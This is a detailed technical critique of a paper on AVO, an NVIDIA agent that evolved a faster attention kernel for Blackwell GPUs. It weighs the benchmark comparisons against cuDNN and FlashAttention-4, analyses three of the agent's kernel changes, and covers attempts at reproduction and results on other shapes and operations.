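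An older cuDNN doesn't explain the difference either. The FA4 developers list two versions in their appendix, 9.13 and 9.19.1.2, and found FA4 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as 9.13. A kernel that beats FA4 by several percent would therefore beat 9.13 by well over 10%. AVO beat the printed cuDNN speeds by only 3.6% to 7.5%, so those speeds must come from 9.19.1.2, apparently the same release that Chen and colleagues ran. The two teams also used the same versions of CUDA and PyTorch. The remaining possible explanations are the state of FA4's code, the settings each team used to call the two kernels, and conditions that changed between tests on the same machine.

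In the FA4 paper, cuDNN and FA4 are about equally fast on causal attention, while NVIDIA measured cuDNN, its own library, as clearly faster. Each team's product did relatively better in that team's own tests. This need not involve any unfairness, since people tend to know the best settings for software they wrote. But the choice of who runs the baseline can shift a margin by several percentage points, which is about the size of the leads in question.

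The main comparison is better because all three kernels ran on the same machine, while the second combines AVO speeds from one laboratory with baseline speeds from another. The second is useful for checking that the result does not depend entirely on NVIDIA's own baseline measurements, and AVO leads in every setting. Chen and colleagues call the two sets of results "broadly consistent". That is fair for the direction of the result but less so for the size of the lead over cuDNN, which roughly doubles at the top of the range.

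### Peak speed and running time

The AVO kernel peaked at 1,668 TFLOPS, 3.4% above the 1,613 that Zadouri and colleagues report for FA4. The hardware limit for BF16 matrix multiplication is 2,250 TFLOPS, so AVO used about 74% of the tensor cores' capacity and FA4 about 71%. The gain is roughly a twelfth of the capacity that FA4 left unused. The two peaks were measured on different machines, so the 3.4% has the same uncertainty as the second comparison.

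AVO's lead in peak speed is much smaller than 10.5% because each kernel's peak is its best result across all settings, and the two kernels may reach their peaks in different settings. In the comparison with the printed speeds, AVO's largest leads over both baselines came in the causal setting with eight short sequences of 4,096 tokens each. That setting also has the least arithmetic, so fixed overhead, such as starting and finishing the kernel, takes up a larger share of the time.

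One non-causal pass over a single sequence of 32,768 tokens requires 8.8 trillion operations, which take 5.27 milliseconds at 1,668 TFLOPS and 5.45 milliseconds at 1,613 TFLOPS. The higher throughput therefore saves about 0.18 milliseconds for one layer of a model.

### Forty versions in seven days

Chen and colleagues count at least 500 ideas for the run, about one every 20 minutes around the clock. At most 8% of them led to a committed version.

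The kernel started out far behind the two expert implementations. Chen and colleagues describe the early versions as closing the gap between those and a naive implementation. The agent could read FA4's source, but it had to reimplement any technique it borrowed, because FA4 is written in CuTe-DSL, a GPU language embedded in Python, and the agent worked in CUDA and PTX.

Progress came in jumps. Between them lay plateaus on which the agent committed new versions without any measurable change in speed. The commit rule allows this, since a new version only has to match the best one so far, so 40 committed versions do not mean 40 improvements. Chen and colleagues single out five versions with the largest gains:

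| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| 8 | Interleaved the two matrix multiplications and stored the causal mask as bits |
| 13 | Reorganized the softmax into a single pass |
| 20 | Removed a branch from the rescaling and used a lighter memory fence |
| 30 | Let the correction warps start work earlier |
| 33 | Moved registers from the softmax warps to other warps |

They analyze the last three in detail and only name the first two. Interleaving lets the tensor cores compute scores for one piece of work while another is still in its softmax. FA4 does something similar with its two tiles of queries, so version 8's gain probably came more from catching up with FA4 than from a new idea.

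The other part of version 8 concerns the causal mask. A bitmask uses one bit per score to record whether the kernel must block that score, so one 32-bit register can hold the mask for 32 scores.

Version 13 changed how a thread processes its row of scores. In FA4, a thread loads the whole row, finds the maximum, exponentiates the scores and adds them up. Version 13 combines some of these steps in a single pass, so the thread does not have to go back over the same values. The exponentials depend on the maximum, which the thread has not yet found when the pass begins, and Chen and colleagues do not say how the agent handled this. One known way is to apply online softmax to smaller pieces of the row.

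The largest gains per version came in the first half of the run. From version 21 onward, improvements were smaller and came mostly from finer scheduling and a better division of registers and other resources. Chen and colleagues compare this with ordinary kernel development, where engineers also find the big gains first. The late gains still mattered because the average lead over cuDNN was less than 2%, so even a few small improvements could decide which kernel was faster. The slowdown makes it doubtful that another week would have brought a similar gain, although the agent never reached a proven limit.

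Chen and colleagues argue that no human engineer could explore so many directions in a week. This is plausible, but they did not give a human the same task. Comparing the agent's seven days with the months that experts spent on cuDNN and FA4 would exaggerate its speed. Unlike the agent, those experts started without FA4's finished code to read, and they also built much more than forward attention in BF16 with a head dimension of 128. FA4 handles other head dimensions and the backward pass, while cuDNN also supports 8-bit formats, dropout, sliding windows and several generations of chips.

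### Cost and the number of runs

Neither version of the AVO paper gives the agent's token usage or the cost of the seven-day run. The run's length is not enough to determine either figure, because an agent that spends most of its time waiting for compilers and timing scripts uses far fewer tokens than one that reasons continuously, and the supervisor's reviews use additional tokens. Without these figures, nobody outside NVIDIA can say whether the agent was cheaper than the engineers whose work it improved on.

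Chen and colleagues also do not say how many seven-day runs they made. They mention "the 7-day run that produced our final multi-head attention kernel", which leaves open whether other runs produced kernels that they did not use. Beating cuDNN in a single attempt would suggest that the method is dependable, but if they made ten runs and published the best, a new user should expect a worse result and a much larger bill. The gain over cuDNN is small enough that a typical run might then not beat it at all.

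They do report repeated runs for other kernels. In the experiment where lineages exchanged kernels, the baseline was the best of eight separate runs, which suggests they expected results to differ from run to run. For the attention kernel, the ten repetitions measure only how much the timing of one finished program varies, not how much the outcome of the search varies.

### Release and attempts at reproduction

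Chen and colleagues link to no code for the kernels or the agent, even in the November version of the paper. The paper's Hugging Face page, where researchers often attach models and data, had no linked models, datasets or demos at the end of May. In August, NVIDIA repeated the attention results in its blog post and called AVO a research project, but did not mention releasing the kernels or using them in a product.

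Outsiders can download cuDNN 9.19.1 and the named commit of FA4 and measure both, but they cannot run the kernel that is supposedly faster or check its output on inputs of their choice. They can still modify their own kernels to try the optimizations that Chen and colleagues describe, or build a similar agent.

One developer took the second route. The *AVO research notes* (2026), a public GitHub repository, document an attempt to rebuild the system for Ampere, a generation of NVIDIA chips from before Hopper, and to outperform FlashAttention-2. The developer set up the scoring, the lineage and the rules for accepting a new version before letting a language model propose changes. The software could compile and score simple modifications, but it had not produced any new attention kernel that passed those rules.

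The attempt failed because the developer ran short of credit on OpenRouter, the paid service through which the agent used Claude Opus 4.7. On 11 May the service began rejecting requests that the remaining credit could not cover. One request was for up to 4,000 tokens of output when the credit covered 1,422, and ten minutes later it covered only 669. Another had a prompt of 27,857 tokens, nearly four times what the account could pay for. The attempt shows how quickly an agent of this kind can exhaust a private budget, but not whether AVO's method works. Even a success would not have tested the B200 results, since Ampere lacks the tensor memory and much of the other hardware that the agent's kernel uses.

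### Adoption in cuDNN

cuDNN would be the most natural place to use the kernel, and the AVO team had contact with its maintainers. NVIDIA does not mention AVO in the cuDNN release notes for any version from 9.20.0 to 9.28.1. This is some evidence against adoption, because NVIDIA had credited FA4 for part of an earlier speedup, but it is weak. The notes usually describe a change in a single line, and cuDNN's main attention kernels are closed, so engineers could have used one of the agent's ideas without outsiders noticing.

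A production library would also need far more than the tested kernel provides. Several attention bugs that NVIDIA fixed after version 9.19.1 illustrate the cases such a library has to handle. Version 9.21.1 fixed a bug that could make causal attention hang on Blackwell chips when sequences were extremely long. Version 9.24.1 corrected wrong results that could occur during decode when the number of keys did not fill the last tile and the scores were negative. Tuning a kernel on eight regular shapes may leave such cases untested until people start using it.

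cuDNN now includes open-source alternatives to the closed kernel that AVO was compared with. The package page for version 1.33.0 of cuDNN's programming interface, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 18 November, describes a family of open-source kernels called FROST that covers forward attention in 16-bit formats on chips such as the B200. By default, the software first tries whichever kernel, open or closed, NVIDIA timed as faster for each class of input shapes. NVIDIA does not connect FROST with AVO or suggest on the page that an agent wrote it. A current test of "cuDNN" would have to include both the open and closed kernels.

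### Later versions of the two baselines

cuDNN has advanced nine minor versions since 9.19.1, AVO's baseline. Most of the changes concern operations other than attention, new chips or bug fixes. The exception is version 9.21.0, for which NVIDIA reports faster attention on Blackwell but gives no percentage.

It is unclear how much of this speedup would affect the AVO comparison. NVIDIA lists four causes. Two apply to the backward pass, which AVO did not attempt. These are a new order for computing the gradients of the queries and less contention in adding up gradients for certain special tokens. The third, better load balancing, could help forward causal attention, where some pieces of work are much longer than others. The fourth is a mode in which two SMs carry out one matrix multiplication together, so that each has to load only half of one of the matrices, which reduces shared memory traffic.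 Zadouri and colleagues used this mode for the backward pass, where shared memory is the main bottleneck. Shared memory is not the main bottleneck in the forward pass at a head dimension of 128, so the benefit there may be small.

A small speedup in cuDNN could change the ranking. NVIDIA made Blackwell attention 5–10% faster in cuDNN 9.18.0. If 9.21.0 made the forward pass even 5% faster, AVO's best lead of 3.5% would become a deficit of about 1.4%, but the lead would be unchanged if only the backward pass got faster. Chen and colleagues could settle this by rerunning their timing script with a current cuDNN.

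NVIDIA's published benchmarks do not fill the gap. The company updated its attention figures with the *v1.23.0 release* of the programming interface, and the November package page shows results for the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, with cuDNN as the only competitor. The GB300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, according to Zadouri and colleagues. This removes much of the softmax bottleneck that shaped FA4, so kernels could rank differently on the GB300 than on the B200.

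FA4 has changed too, and its developers have extended it to number formats that AVO's main experiment did not cover. In September, PyTorch's *Low Precision Flash Attention 4*, whose twelve authors include FA4 co-author Markus Hoehnerbach, introduced a version for block-scaled formats, in which small groups of low-precision numbers share a scaling factor. cuDNN had already added support for attention in one such 8-bit format in version 9.21.0. Blackwell's tensor cores multiply 8-bit numbers at up to twice the speed of 16-bit ones, so a model that tolerates the lower precision could gain more from changing formats than from switching to a BF16 kernel that is a few percent faster.

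## Three changes the agent made to the kernel

Chen and colleagues analyze three of the agent's 40 versions in detail. For each one they describe what slowed the kernel down, what the agent changed, and how much faster the new version ran than the one just before it:

| Version | Change | Non-causal gain | Causal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Rescaling without a branch, with a lighter memory fence | 8.1% | 1.6% |
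| 30 | Correction of one query tile during multiplication of the other | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 33 | Registers moved from the softmax warps to the other warps | 2.1% | About 0% |

All three changes affect the correction warps, the four warps that rescale the partial output when the softmax's running maximum rises. FA4 also has correction warps, but they skip most of the rescaling. In the agent's kernel they delayed the rest of the pipeline, and much of the measured progress after version 19 came from reducing that delay.

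### Version 20: rescaling without a branch

The partial output O sits in tensor memory, so to rescale it, a correction warp has to copy it into registers, multiply it and copy it back. MLC's *Flash Attention 4*, a chapter of an online book on GPU programming, gives the code for this step in a kernel modeled on FA4. For each block of keys, the softmax warps compute a correction factor for each row, which is exactly 1 if the row's maximum has not risen past the threshold. Each thread of a correction warp reads the factor for one row, and the warp's 32 threads then vote on whether to rescale. A warp that skips the work must still signal that O is ready for the next multiplication.

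Version 19 of the agent's kernel had a check of this kind. It avoided unnecessary rescaling, but the threads of a warp had to synchronize for the check on every block. The branch also kept the kernel from using a memory fence with less overhead.

In version 20 the agent removed the branch. For one row with correction factor c, the change amounts to this:

Before: if any row in the warp needs rescaling, O = c · O

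After: c′ = c if this row needs rescaling, otherwise 1; then O = c′ · O

The kernel chooses between c and 1 with a "predicated select", an instruction that every thread executes the same way, whichever value it gets. Chen and colleagues describe the overhead of computing the factor and selecting a value as negligible compared with the synchronization it replaced.

They do not discuss the time needed to move O. Without a branch, the warps presumably copy O out and back for every block, even when every factor is 1. One query tile has 16,384 numbers of four bytes each, so each copy moves 64 kilobytes in each direction. FA4's check is meant to avoid this traffic. The agent's choice can still make the kernel faster, because the correction warps work alongside the softmax warps. The next multiplication by V needs both the rescaled output and most of the new weights, and the exponentials for those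 weights take up to 1,024 cycles. Extra rescaling adds little delay if it fits into that time.

The new code's arithmetic is safe because multiplying an ordinary floating-point number by 1.0 leaves it unchanged. With the old branch, some threads of a correction warp could still be writing O while others had gone ahead, so the kernel used a fence that made the warp wait until its writes were complete. Without the branch, all 32 threads follow the same instructions and are together again before the next synchronization point, so a fence that only keeps the operations in order is enough.

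Chen and colleagues also say that removing the branch eliminated divergence within the warp, but this is harder to reconcile with their description of version 19. If a warp branches on whether *any* of its threads needs rescaling, all 32 threads get the same answer and take the same path, as in FA4. The vote and the stricter fence therefore seem to have slowed the kernel more than divergence did. How much each one slowed it is unknown, because the 8.1% covers both edits.

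### How often a kernel can skip the rescaling

A branch saves time only if it lets the kernel skip the work often enough, and FA4 skips it nearly every time. Frye, Wang and Feng (2025), in *We reverse-engineered Flash Attention 4*, report a remark by Tri Dao, one of FA4's developers, that the threshold cut the number of corrections by a factor of 10. Zhang (2026), in *Flashattention Analysis*, a reading of FA4's code, says that the threshold was "never triggered in my case".

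Tests commonly draw the queries and keys at random from a standard normal distribution. After division by √d, the scores then have a standard deviation of about 1. The largest of the first 128 scores in a row is typically about 2.6, and the largest of 32,768 is about 4.1. That rise of 1.5 is about 2.2 in powers of two, far below the threshold of 8, so the kernel should never need to rescale after the first block.

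Version 19 may have been in a worse position. Chen and colleagues describe it as skipping the rescaling when the maximum was unchanged, and they mention no threshold. With random scores, the chance that block j contains a row's new maximum is 1/j. If the 32 rows of a warp are roughly independent, the chance that none of them has a new maximum is

(1 − 1/j)³²

The chance that a warp can skip rescaling is only 36% at the 32nd block, the last one in a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Across all the blocks after the first, a warp could skip about 15% of its rescalings at 4,096 tokens and about 68% at 32,768. On short sequences, a kernel with this rule would hold a vote on every block and still usually have to rescale.

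The 8.1% therefore doesn't mean that FA4 is 8.1% slower than it needs to be. If version 19 lacked the threshold, its branch saved much less work than FA4's does. FA4's code is open, so anyone with a B200 could remove the vote and time the result, which would be a much better test of the agent's idea. The outcome might also depend on the data, because a kernel that always rescales does the same work for every input, while FA4 slows down if the maxima jump often.

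### The smaller gain on causal attention

The gain from version 20 was five times as large on non-causal attention as on causal attention. Chen and colleagues say this is because the branchless code handles only blocks with no masked scores, and causal attention still uses the old branch for the other blocks.

This is true, but the effect seems too small. A kernel with FA4's tile sizes processes 256 queries at a time against blocks of 128 keys. If it skips blocks that lie entirely beyond the mask, only the last two blocks of keys for each group of 256 queries contain masked scores. At 4,096 tokens that is 32 of 272 blocks, or 12%. At 32,768 tokens it is 256 of 16,512, or less than 2%. The agent's kernel may divide the work somewhat differently, but it must skip most of the empty half of the score matrix, or it could not keep up with FA4 on causal attention.

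An 8.1% gain in throughput cuts running time by 7.5%. If every unmasked causal block had saved as much time, causal attention would have become 7–8% faster, not 1.6%, so something else must have limited the gain. Perhaps the correction warps were not the bottleneck there, because the kernel lost more time to applying the mask or to the uneven lengths of the pieces of work. Versions 30 and 33 fit this explanation, since they also sped up the correction warps and helped causal attention much less. Chen and colleagues do not explain those two differences.

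### Version 30: correcting one tile while multiplying the other

Like FA4, the agent's kernel works on two tiles of queries at once. In version 29, the correction warps could not start on either tile's partial output until the tensor cores had finished multiplying the weights by V for both. In version 30, they start on tile 1 while the tensor cores are still working on tile 2. If P1·V and P2·V stand for the two multiplications, the change looks like this:

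```
Version 29
  Tensor cores      [   P1·V    ][   P2·V    ]
  Correction warps  [   wait    ][   wait    ][ correct 1 ][ correct 2 ]

Version 30
  Tensor cores      [   P1·V    ][   P2·V    ]
  Correction warps  [   wait    ][ correct 1 ][ correct 2 ]
```

The drawing shows every step at the same length and leaves out the rest of the kernel's work, so the saving looks far bigger than the measured 1.1%. In practice, the tensor cores can fill much of the gap with other work, such as computing scores for the next block of keys.

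The overlap is safe because the tiles do not depend on each other. Each has its own queries, running maximum, running total, and partial output. In MLC's kernel, the two partial outputs occupy separate columns of tensor memory, so a warp correcting tile 1 cannot change the output that the tensor cores are accumulating for tile 2. The correction warps need only a reliable signal that tile 1 is finished.

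On Blackwell, the tensor cores run independently of the warp that launches them, so the warp has to request a signal that they have finished. According to MLC, the signal covers the relevant operations that the same thread launched before the request. A single request placed after both multiplications would produce no signal until both were complete, which is how version 29 behaved. To start earlier, the kernel needs a request between the two. Chen and colleagues do not say how the agent arranged the signals, but an edit of this kind can be very short.

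The AVO paper describes the correction warps' task here as "normalizing" the output. In FA4, that word would suggest the final division by the softmax total, which happens once per tile, after the last block of keys. The measured gain averaged 1.1%, which points to a wait that occurred more often. One multiplication by V takes 512 cycles for a tile, and the tensor cores need at least 65,536 cycles for two tiles and 32 blocks of keys. Hiding a single multiplication could therefore save at most 0.8% at 4,096 tokens and 0.1% at 32,768. Most likely the correction warps were waiting on every block, and version 30 also let them rescale earlier.

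FA4 probably never had this problem. In Zhang's account of its code, the matrix-multiply warp signals the final output of each tile separately, and the correction warps rescale one tile while the other tile's multiplications are in progress. Zhang says FA4 uses two tiles so that rescaling one does not have to delay the other. The agent seems to have built a kernel with an unnecessary wait, then found and removed it some ten versions later.

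### Version 33: eight registers per thread

An SM has 65,536 registers. Since a warp has 32 threads, giving each thread of a warp one more register uses up 32 of them, so the whole supply amounts to 2,048 registers per thread, summed over all the warps. In version 32, the agent's kernel divided them as FA4 does. Version 33 moved a few:

| Group | Warps | Registers per thread, version 32 | Registers per thread, version 33 |
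|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 8 | 192 | 184 |
| Correction | 4 | 80 | 88 |
| Loading, multiplication and storing | 4 | 48 | 56 |

Both divisions use the full supply:

8 × 192 + 4 × 80 + 4 × 48 = 1,536 + 320 + 192 = 2,048

8 × 184 + 4 × 88 + 4 × 56 = 1,472 + 352 + 224 = 2,048

Taking 8 registers from each thread in eight warps frees enough to give 8 more to each thread in the other eight. The change cannot affect the kernel's output, because it only determines where the threads keep their values. But it could slow the kernel if a group that gives up registers no longer has enough.

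A profile had shown that the correction warps, which handle long rows of output, were already short of registers and were spilling values to slower memory. The spills added some writes and reads to each round of rescaling. With 88 registers, the warps spilled fewer values, and non-causal attention became 2.1% faster.

The softmax warps could spare the registers because the agent's softmax works through each row of scores in small fragments and uses packed arithmetic, in which one instruction operates on two numbers. FA4's softmax threads each hold a whole row at once, so they need more registers. Copying the new register division into FA4 might therefore make it slower, because its softmax threads could start to spill.

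The register shortage in the correction warps was also specific to this code. MLC's kernel gives each softmax thread 200 registers, each correction thread 64 and each remaining thread 48, which also adds up to the full supply. Its correction warps need only 64 because they load and rescale 16 numbers of each row at a time. The agent could perhaps have stopped the spilling by processing the output in smaller pieces, though this would have required more separate loads.

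Chen and colleagues connect the gain to version 30, which had the correction warps work at the same time as the second multiplication. After that change, stalls in these warps that had once been harmless held up the whole kernel. The link may go back to version 20. If that version made the correction warps move the whole output for every block, it gave them more work, and versions 30 and 33 then recovered some of the added time. FA4's correction warps skip most of their rescaling, so a few spilled values would matter less there.

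### How the gains relate to the lead over FA4

Multiplied together, the three gains come to 11.6% for non-causal attention (1.081 × 1.011 × 1.021) and 2.0% for causal attention (1.016 × 1.004). By contrast, the final kernel leads FA4 by up to 10.5% on causal attention but only by a small margin on non-causal attention.

The gains can exceed the lead because each gain compares a version with the agent's own previous version, while the lead compares the finished kernel with someone else's. On non-causal attention, the finished kernel beat the speeds reported in the FA4 paper by 2.3% to 3.9%. Subtracting the 11.6% gain puts version 19 about 7–8% behind FA4, or further if other late versions also helped, so the agent's largest gains went mostly into catching up.

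In NVIDIA's own measurements of causal attention, the finished kernel was on average 6.4% to 9.1% faster than FA4. The three changes account for 2.0%, so roughly 4% to 7% must have come from elsewhere. Plausible sources are version 8, which stored the causal mask as bits, and version 13, which reorganized the softmax, but neither has a published figure. Chen and colleagues say that the many smaller refinements also added up to a substantial gain. The changes they analyze in detail therefore explain little of the 10.5% in the abstract, and the paper says little about the changes that explain most of it.

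Chen and colleagues call these measurements an "ablation", which can also mislead. They compared neighboring versions in the order the agent produced them, whereas an ablation normally removes one part from the finished system to see how much worse it gets. The order affects the result. If the agent had moved the registers before version 30, when a delay in the correction warps mattered less, the same edit might have gained almost nothing.

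### What the agent took from FA4

The agent had FA4's source code in its knowledge base, and much of the finished kernel's structure matches FA4's. Both kernels use two query tiles, the same division of work among warps and a separate correction group. The agent's kernel also used FA4's register division until version 33.

Version 20 departs from FA4 the most, by removing the vote. The agent kept FA4's factor of 1 for rows that need no rescaling, which FA4 already applies when a warp has to rescale only some of its rows. Rescaling on every block is the older method, used in plain online softmax, and replacing a branch with a select is a standard trick in GPU programming. The new element is the combination of the two in a separate group of warps, together with the lighter fence that it allows.

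Engineers who have studied FA4 thought highly of conditional rescaling, which the agent partly undid. Frye and colleagues, who work at the cloud company Modal, called it "a good, and very portable, idea". Zadouri and colleagues value it for removing many calculations from the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the total running time. The agent's result does not refute them, since moving the rescaling to separate warps had already taken much of it off that path. The result suggests that the two FA4 techniques overlap, so skipping the rescaling may save less time when the correction warps are in place. FA4's developers have not published separate measurements of the two.

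Version 30 looks like a repair that brought the kernel level with FA4. Version 33 adjusted FA4's numbers to suit a softmax that needed fewer registers. A specialist would recognize all three changes as ordinary tuning rather than new algorithms. That isn't much of a criticism, because most late work on a mature kernel is tuning of this kind, and cuDNN's engineers gain their few percent per release the same way.

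It is hard to say how much the agent would have achieved without FA4's code. Chen and colleagues ran tests without the knowledge base, but they used other kernels and removed the manuals along with the source code. The underlying language model may also have seen FA4 in training, since the code had been public for months.

### The claim of hardware-level reasoning

Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent performs "genuine hardware-level reasoning rather than superficial code transformations". They argue that each change required the agent to consider several parts of the hardware together. The changes to the branch and the fence in version 20 are the best example. Putting the lighter fence into version 19 would have been unsafe, and removing the branch alone would have achieved only part of the gain. An agent that edited single lines without considering their effects would be unlikely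 to combine the two changes correctly.

The sequence of versions also supports them. A profile showed spilling in the correction warps, so the agent moved registers to them from the one group that had some to spare, as a competent engineer would.

But the argument has a selection problem. The agent tried more than 500 ideas, and the three in the analysis are among the most successful. People can explain almost any successful kernel edit in terms of the hardware afterwards, even if it began as a guess. Chen and colleagues describe each change in their own words and do not quote the agent's notes from before the test, so readers cannot tell whether the agent predicted an 8% gain from version 20, predicted 1%, or was trying one of a dozen variants.

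The register change needed little insight once the profile was available. The hardware allocates registers in multiples of 8 per thread. If the softmax threads keep at least 160, only about a hundred ways of dividing the registers use the full supply, and a simple script could time them all. Recognizing that the change was worth trying at that point in the run was harder.

NVIDIA says in its August blog post that small changes affect a kernel in ways that are "hard to predict without execution". If so, the agent's success depended heavily on its ability to run hundreds of tests, and it used reasoning mainly to choose which ones to run.

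Human experts also rely on measurement. Zadouri and colleagues chose the share of exponentials that FA4 computes with a polynomial by experiment. Frye and colleagues tried and failed to derive from hardware speeds why FA4 gives eight warps to softmax and four to correction, and guessed that its developers had chosen the numbers by benchmarking. The agent's use of measurement is therefore not a fair reason to deny that it reasons.

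The weaker part of the claim is therefore well supported. These edits were not superficial, since they changed the timing of the warps and the order of their memory operations while the output stayed correct in the tests. To establish the stronger part, Chen and colleagues could have the agent write down, before each test, which bottleneck an edit should relieve and by how much. Its conversation history may already contain such predictions for the more than 500 ideas from the seven-day run, including the hundreds that failed. Comparing these predictions with the measured results would show how often the agent understood the hardware and how often it was lucky.

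## Results on other input shapes and other kernels

NVIDIA compared the agent's kernel with cuDNN and FA4 on the same eight settings used to score it during the search. A search scored this way can overfit, meaning it finds changes that help only on the tested inputs.

Input shape strongly affects how fully a kernel uses the GPU. With FA4's tile sizes, 16 heads and no causal mask, eight sequences of 4,096 tokens make 2,048 equal pieces of work, which keep all 148 SMs busy for 13 rounds and leave 24 idle in the 14th. Two such sequences make 512 pieces, which fill three rounds and leave 80 SMs idle in the fourth. A kernel tuned to one of these cases may divide its work badly in the other. If AVO's small lead came from this kind of tuning, it could disappear on other inputs.

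### Grouped-query attention

Chen and colleagues first asked the agent to adapt its finished multi-head kernel to grouped-query attention. The agent took about 30 minutes, with no human guidance on what to change. They tested two layouts from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, both with 32 query heads. The heads share four sets of keys and values in Qwen3-30B-A3B and eight in Qwen3-8B.

The adapted kernel beat both baselines in all 16 settings. On causal attention, it was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN and up to 9.3% faster than FA4. On non-causal attention, the gains were up to 6.0% over cuDNN and up to 4.5% over FA4.

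The half-hour adaptation required only a modest change. Each query head does the same arithmetic as before, and the kernel only has to find the right set of keys and values for it. The softmax, the rescaling and the division of registers can stay as they were. Sequence lengths and batch sizes also matched the original benchmark, so this is a weak test of overfitting.

On grouped-query attention, the lead over cuDNN reached 7.0%, twice the best multi-head figure, although the agent had spent only 30 minutes on this kernel and a week on multi-head attention. The lead was probably larger because NVIDIA's engineers had left more room for improvement in cuDNN's grouped-query attention.

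### Eighty shapes per kernel family

A much harder test came with the second version of the paper. Chen and colleagues ran both kernels on every combination of five batch sizes (1 to 16), eight sequence lengths (1,024 to 131,072 tokens) and the two masks. The smallest input is a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the largest has about 2.1 million tokens in total. The table gives the geometric mean of AVO's speedups and the number of shapes on which it was faster:

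| Kernel | Lead over cuDNN | Faster than cuDNN | Lead over FA4 | Faster than FA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 9.97% | 68 of 80 | 3.03% | 74 of 80 |
| Grouped-query | 7.07% | 75 of 80 | 2.45% | 68 of 80 |

The agent tuned on eight of the 80 multi-head attention shapes. If those eight gave the same leads as in the main benchmark, AVO's lead on the 72 new shapes averages about 11% over cuDNN and just under 3% over FA4. Its lead over FA4 on the eight tuned shapes averaged roughly 3% to 5%, so the lead may shrink a little on new shapes, but most of it remains.

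Agents do not always produce a solution that is fast across many input shapes. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study led by a different Chen at Tsinghua University, measured how much speed is lost when one solution has to serve many inputs. The researchers ran Claude Fable 5.1 on four GPU operations and timed the resulting kernels on 12 shapes. When each session had to handle only one shape, the kernels averaged 1.18 times the speed of the reference kernels. When a session had to cover every workload in an operation's benchmark, up to 100 of them, the average on the same 12 shapes fell to 0.71 times the reference speed.

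AVO's attention kernel shows no comparable loss, probably because the agent improved the loop over blocks of keys, which the kernel runs for every input. The changes to rescaling, overlap and registers all affect this loop, and a longer sequence just repeats it more times. In other operations, a different input size can shift the bottleneck to another part of the program.

The 80 shapes are still very regular. Every length is a power of two, all the sequences in a batch are equally long, and the head dimension and number format never change. No length leaves a tile partly filled, though partly filled tiles are common in real use and often cause bugs. The sweep is good evidence against overfitting to particular lengths and batch sizes, but it doesn't test irregular inputs.

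### FA4 as the closer rival

In NVIDIA's causal benchmark, cuDNN was faster than FA4 at every length, but the order reverses in the sweep. Over the 80 multi-head shapes, AVO's average leads over cuDNN and FA4 imply that FA4 was about 6.7% faster than cuDNN (1.0997/1.0303 ≈ 1.067). For grouped-query attention, the same calculation puts FA4 4.5% ahead.

cuDNN does worst on long inputs in large batches. Chen and colleagues give separate averages for sequences of 65,536 and 131,072 tokens, with both masks combined:

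| Batch size | Multi-head, over cuDNN | Multi-head, over FA4 | Grouped-query, over cuDNN | Grouped-query, over FA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.94% | 1.77% | 7.68% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 21.10% | 1.35% | 8.59% | 1.15% |
| 8 | 23.92% | 1.89% | 9.04% | 1.24% |
| 16 | 22.70% | 3.42% | 9.13% | 1.29% |

They do not explain the gap. The gap is much wider for multi-head attention, where every head reads its own keys and values, so cuDNN may be losing time on memory traffic. The speedup in cuDNN 9.21.0 may have narrowed the gap since.

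Long inputs account for only part of the lead over cuDNN. The lead averages about 20% on the 16 multi-head shapes in the table and 7.6% on the other 64. Those 64 include the eight benchmark settings, where the lead was under 2%. Without those eight, the average is about 8.5%.

cuDNN was therefore unusually strong on the settings of the FA4 benchmark. One possible reason is that NVIDIA's engineers had tuned cuDNN for this popular set of inputs, in which case the overfitting would be on the side of the baseline. Another is fixed overhead on small inputs. A single sequence of 1,024 tokens needs only 8.6 billion operations, so the cost of starting the kernel could decide the ranking. Publishing the individual results for all 80 shapes would help to separate these explanations.

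The sweep shows that the headline gain of "up to 10.5%" over FA4 is a best case, and a user with varied inputs should expect about 3%. The gain over cuDNN exceeds the headline "up to 3.5%" on most of the grid. If a user picks the faster of FA4 and cuDNN for each shape, AVO's average gain over that choice must be below 3.0% for multi-head attention and at most 2.5% for grouped-query attention.

The *JustGoal* study reports a far larger lead over FA4, with AVO 1.18 times as fast across ten shapes. All ten come from NVIDIA's own benchmark, so they don't show how AVO performs on unfamiliar inputs. The comparison's independence is also doubtful. Chen, Peng and colleagues say they timed every kernel themselves and list AVO's among the publicly released ones, but NVIDIA's paper doesn't link to any code. They report 5,270 microseconds for one non-causal sequence of 32,768 tokens, the same time one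 would calculate from NVIDIA's published peak of 1,668 TFLOPS.

One of the ten results also conflicts with NVIDIA's. On eight non-causal sequences of 4,096 tokens, *JustGoal* reports that AVO is 40% faster than FA4, while NVIDIA found no measurable difference. The most likely explanation is that the study compared NVIDIA's published AVO speeds with FA4 timings from its own machine, where FA4 ran slower. The 3.03% from the sweep is a better estimate, even though it comes from NVIDIA, which made the kernel.

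### Five other operations on Blackwell

Chen and colleagues also gave the agent five operations that need different kernels altogether. They set a budget of seven days each for two of them on the B300, a later Blackwell chip, and 24 hours each for the other three on a B200. The speedups are ratios of running times:

| Operation | Search budget | Reference | AVO's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatedDeltaNet | 7 days, B300 | Flash Linear Attention | Up to 4.1× |
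| Triangle attention | 7 days, B300 | NVIDIA's cuEquivariance | 1.05× to 1.06× |
| Fused FP8 mixture-of-experts | 24 hours, B200 | FlashInfer-Bench | 1.604× on average |
| MXFP4 grouped matrix multiplication | 24 hours, B200 | OpenAI's Triton kernel | 1.102× on average |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention | 24 hours, B200 | MiniMax's own kernel | 1.492× on average |

The agent's kernel was faster than the reference in every comparison, by 5% to more than 300%. A large speedup can mean that the new kernel is very good or that nobody had tuned the reference much for this chip.

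### GatedDeltaNet and triangle attention

GatedDeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which avoids comparing every pair of tokens. Each head instead keeps a matrix S of fixed size as its memory and updates it once per token, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. For a token with key k and value v, the update is

S_new = α · S_old (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the factor α, between 0 and 1, scales down the whole memory. The term with the minus sign erases some of what the memory held for this key, the last term writes the new value, and β controls the strength of both. Each update depends on the previous one, so the operation is poorly suited to a GPU, which needs thousands of operations to run in parallel.

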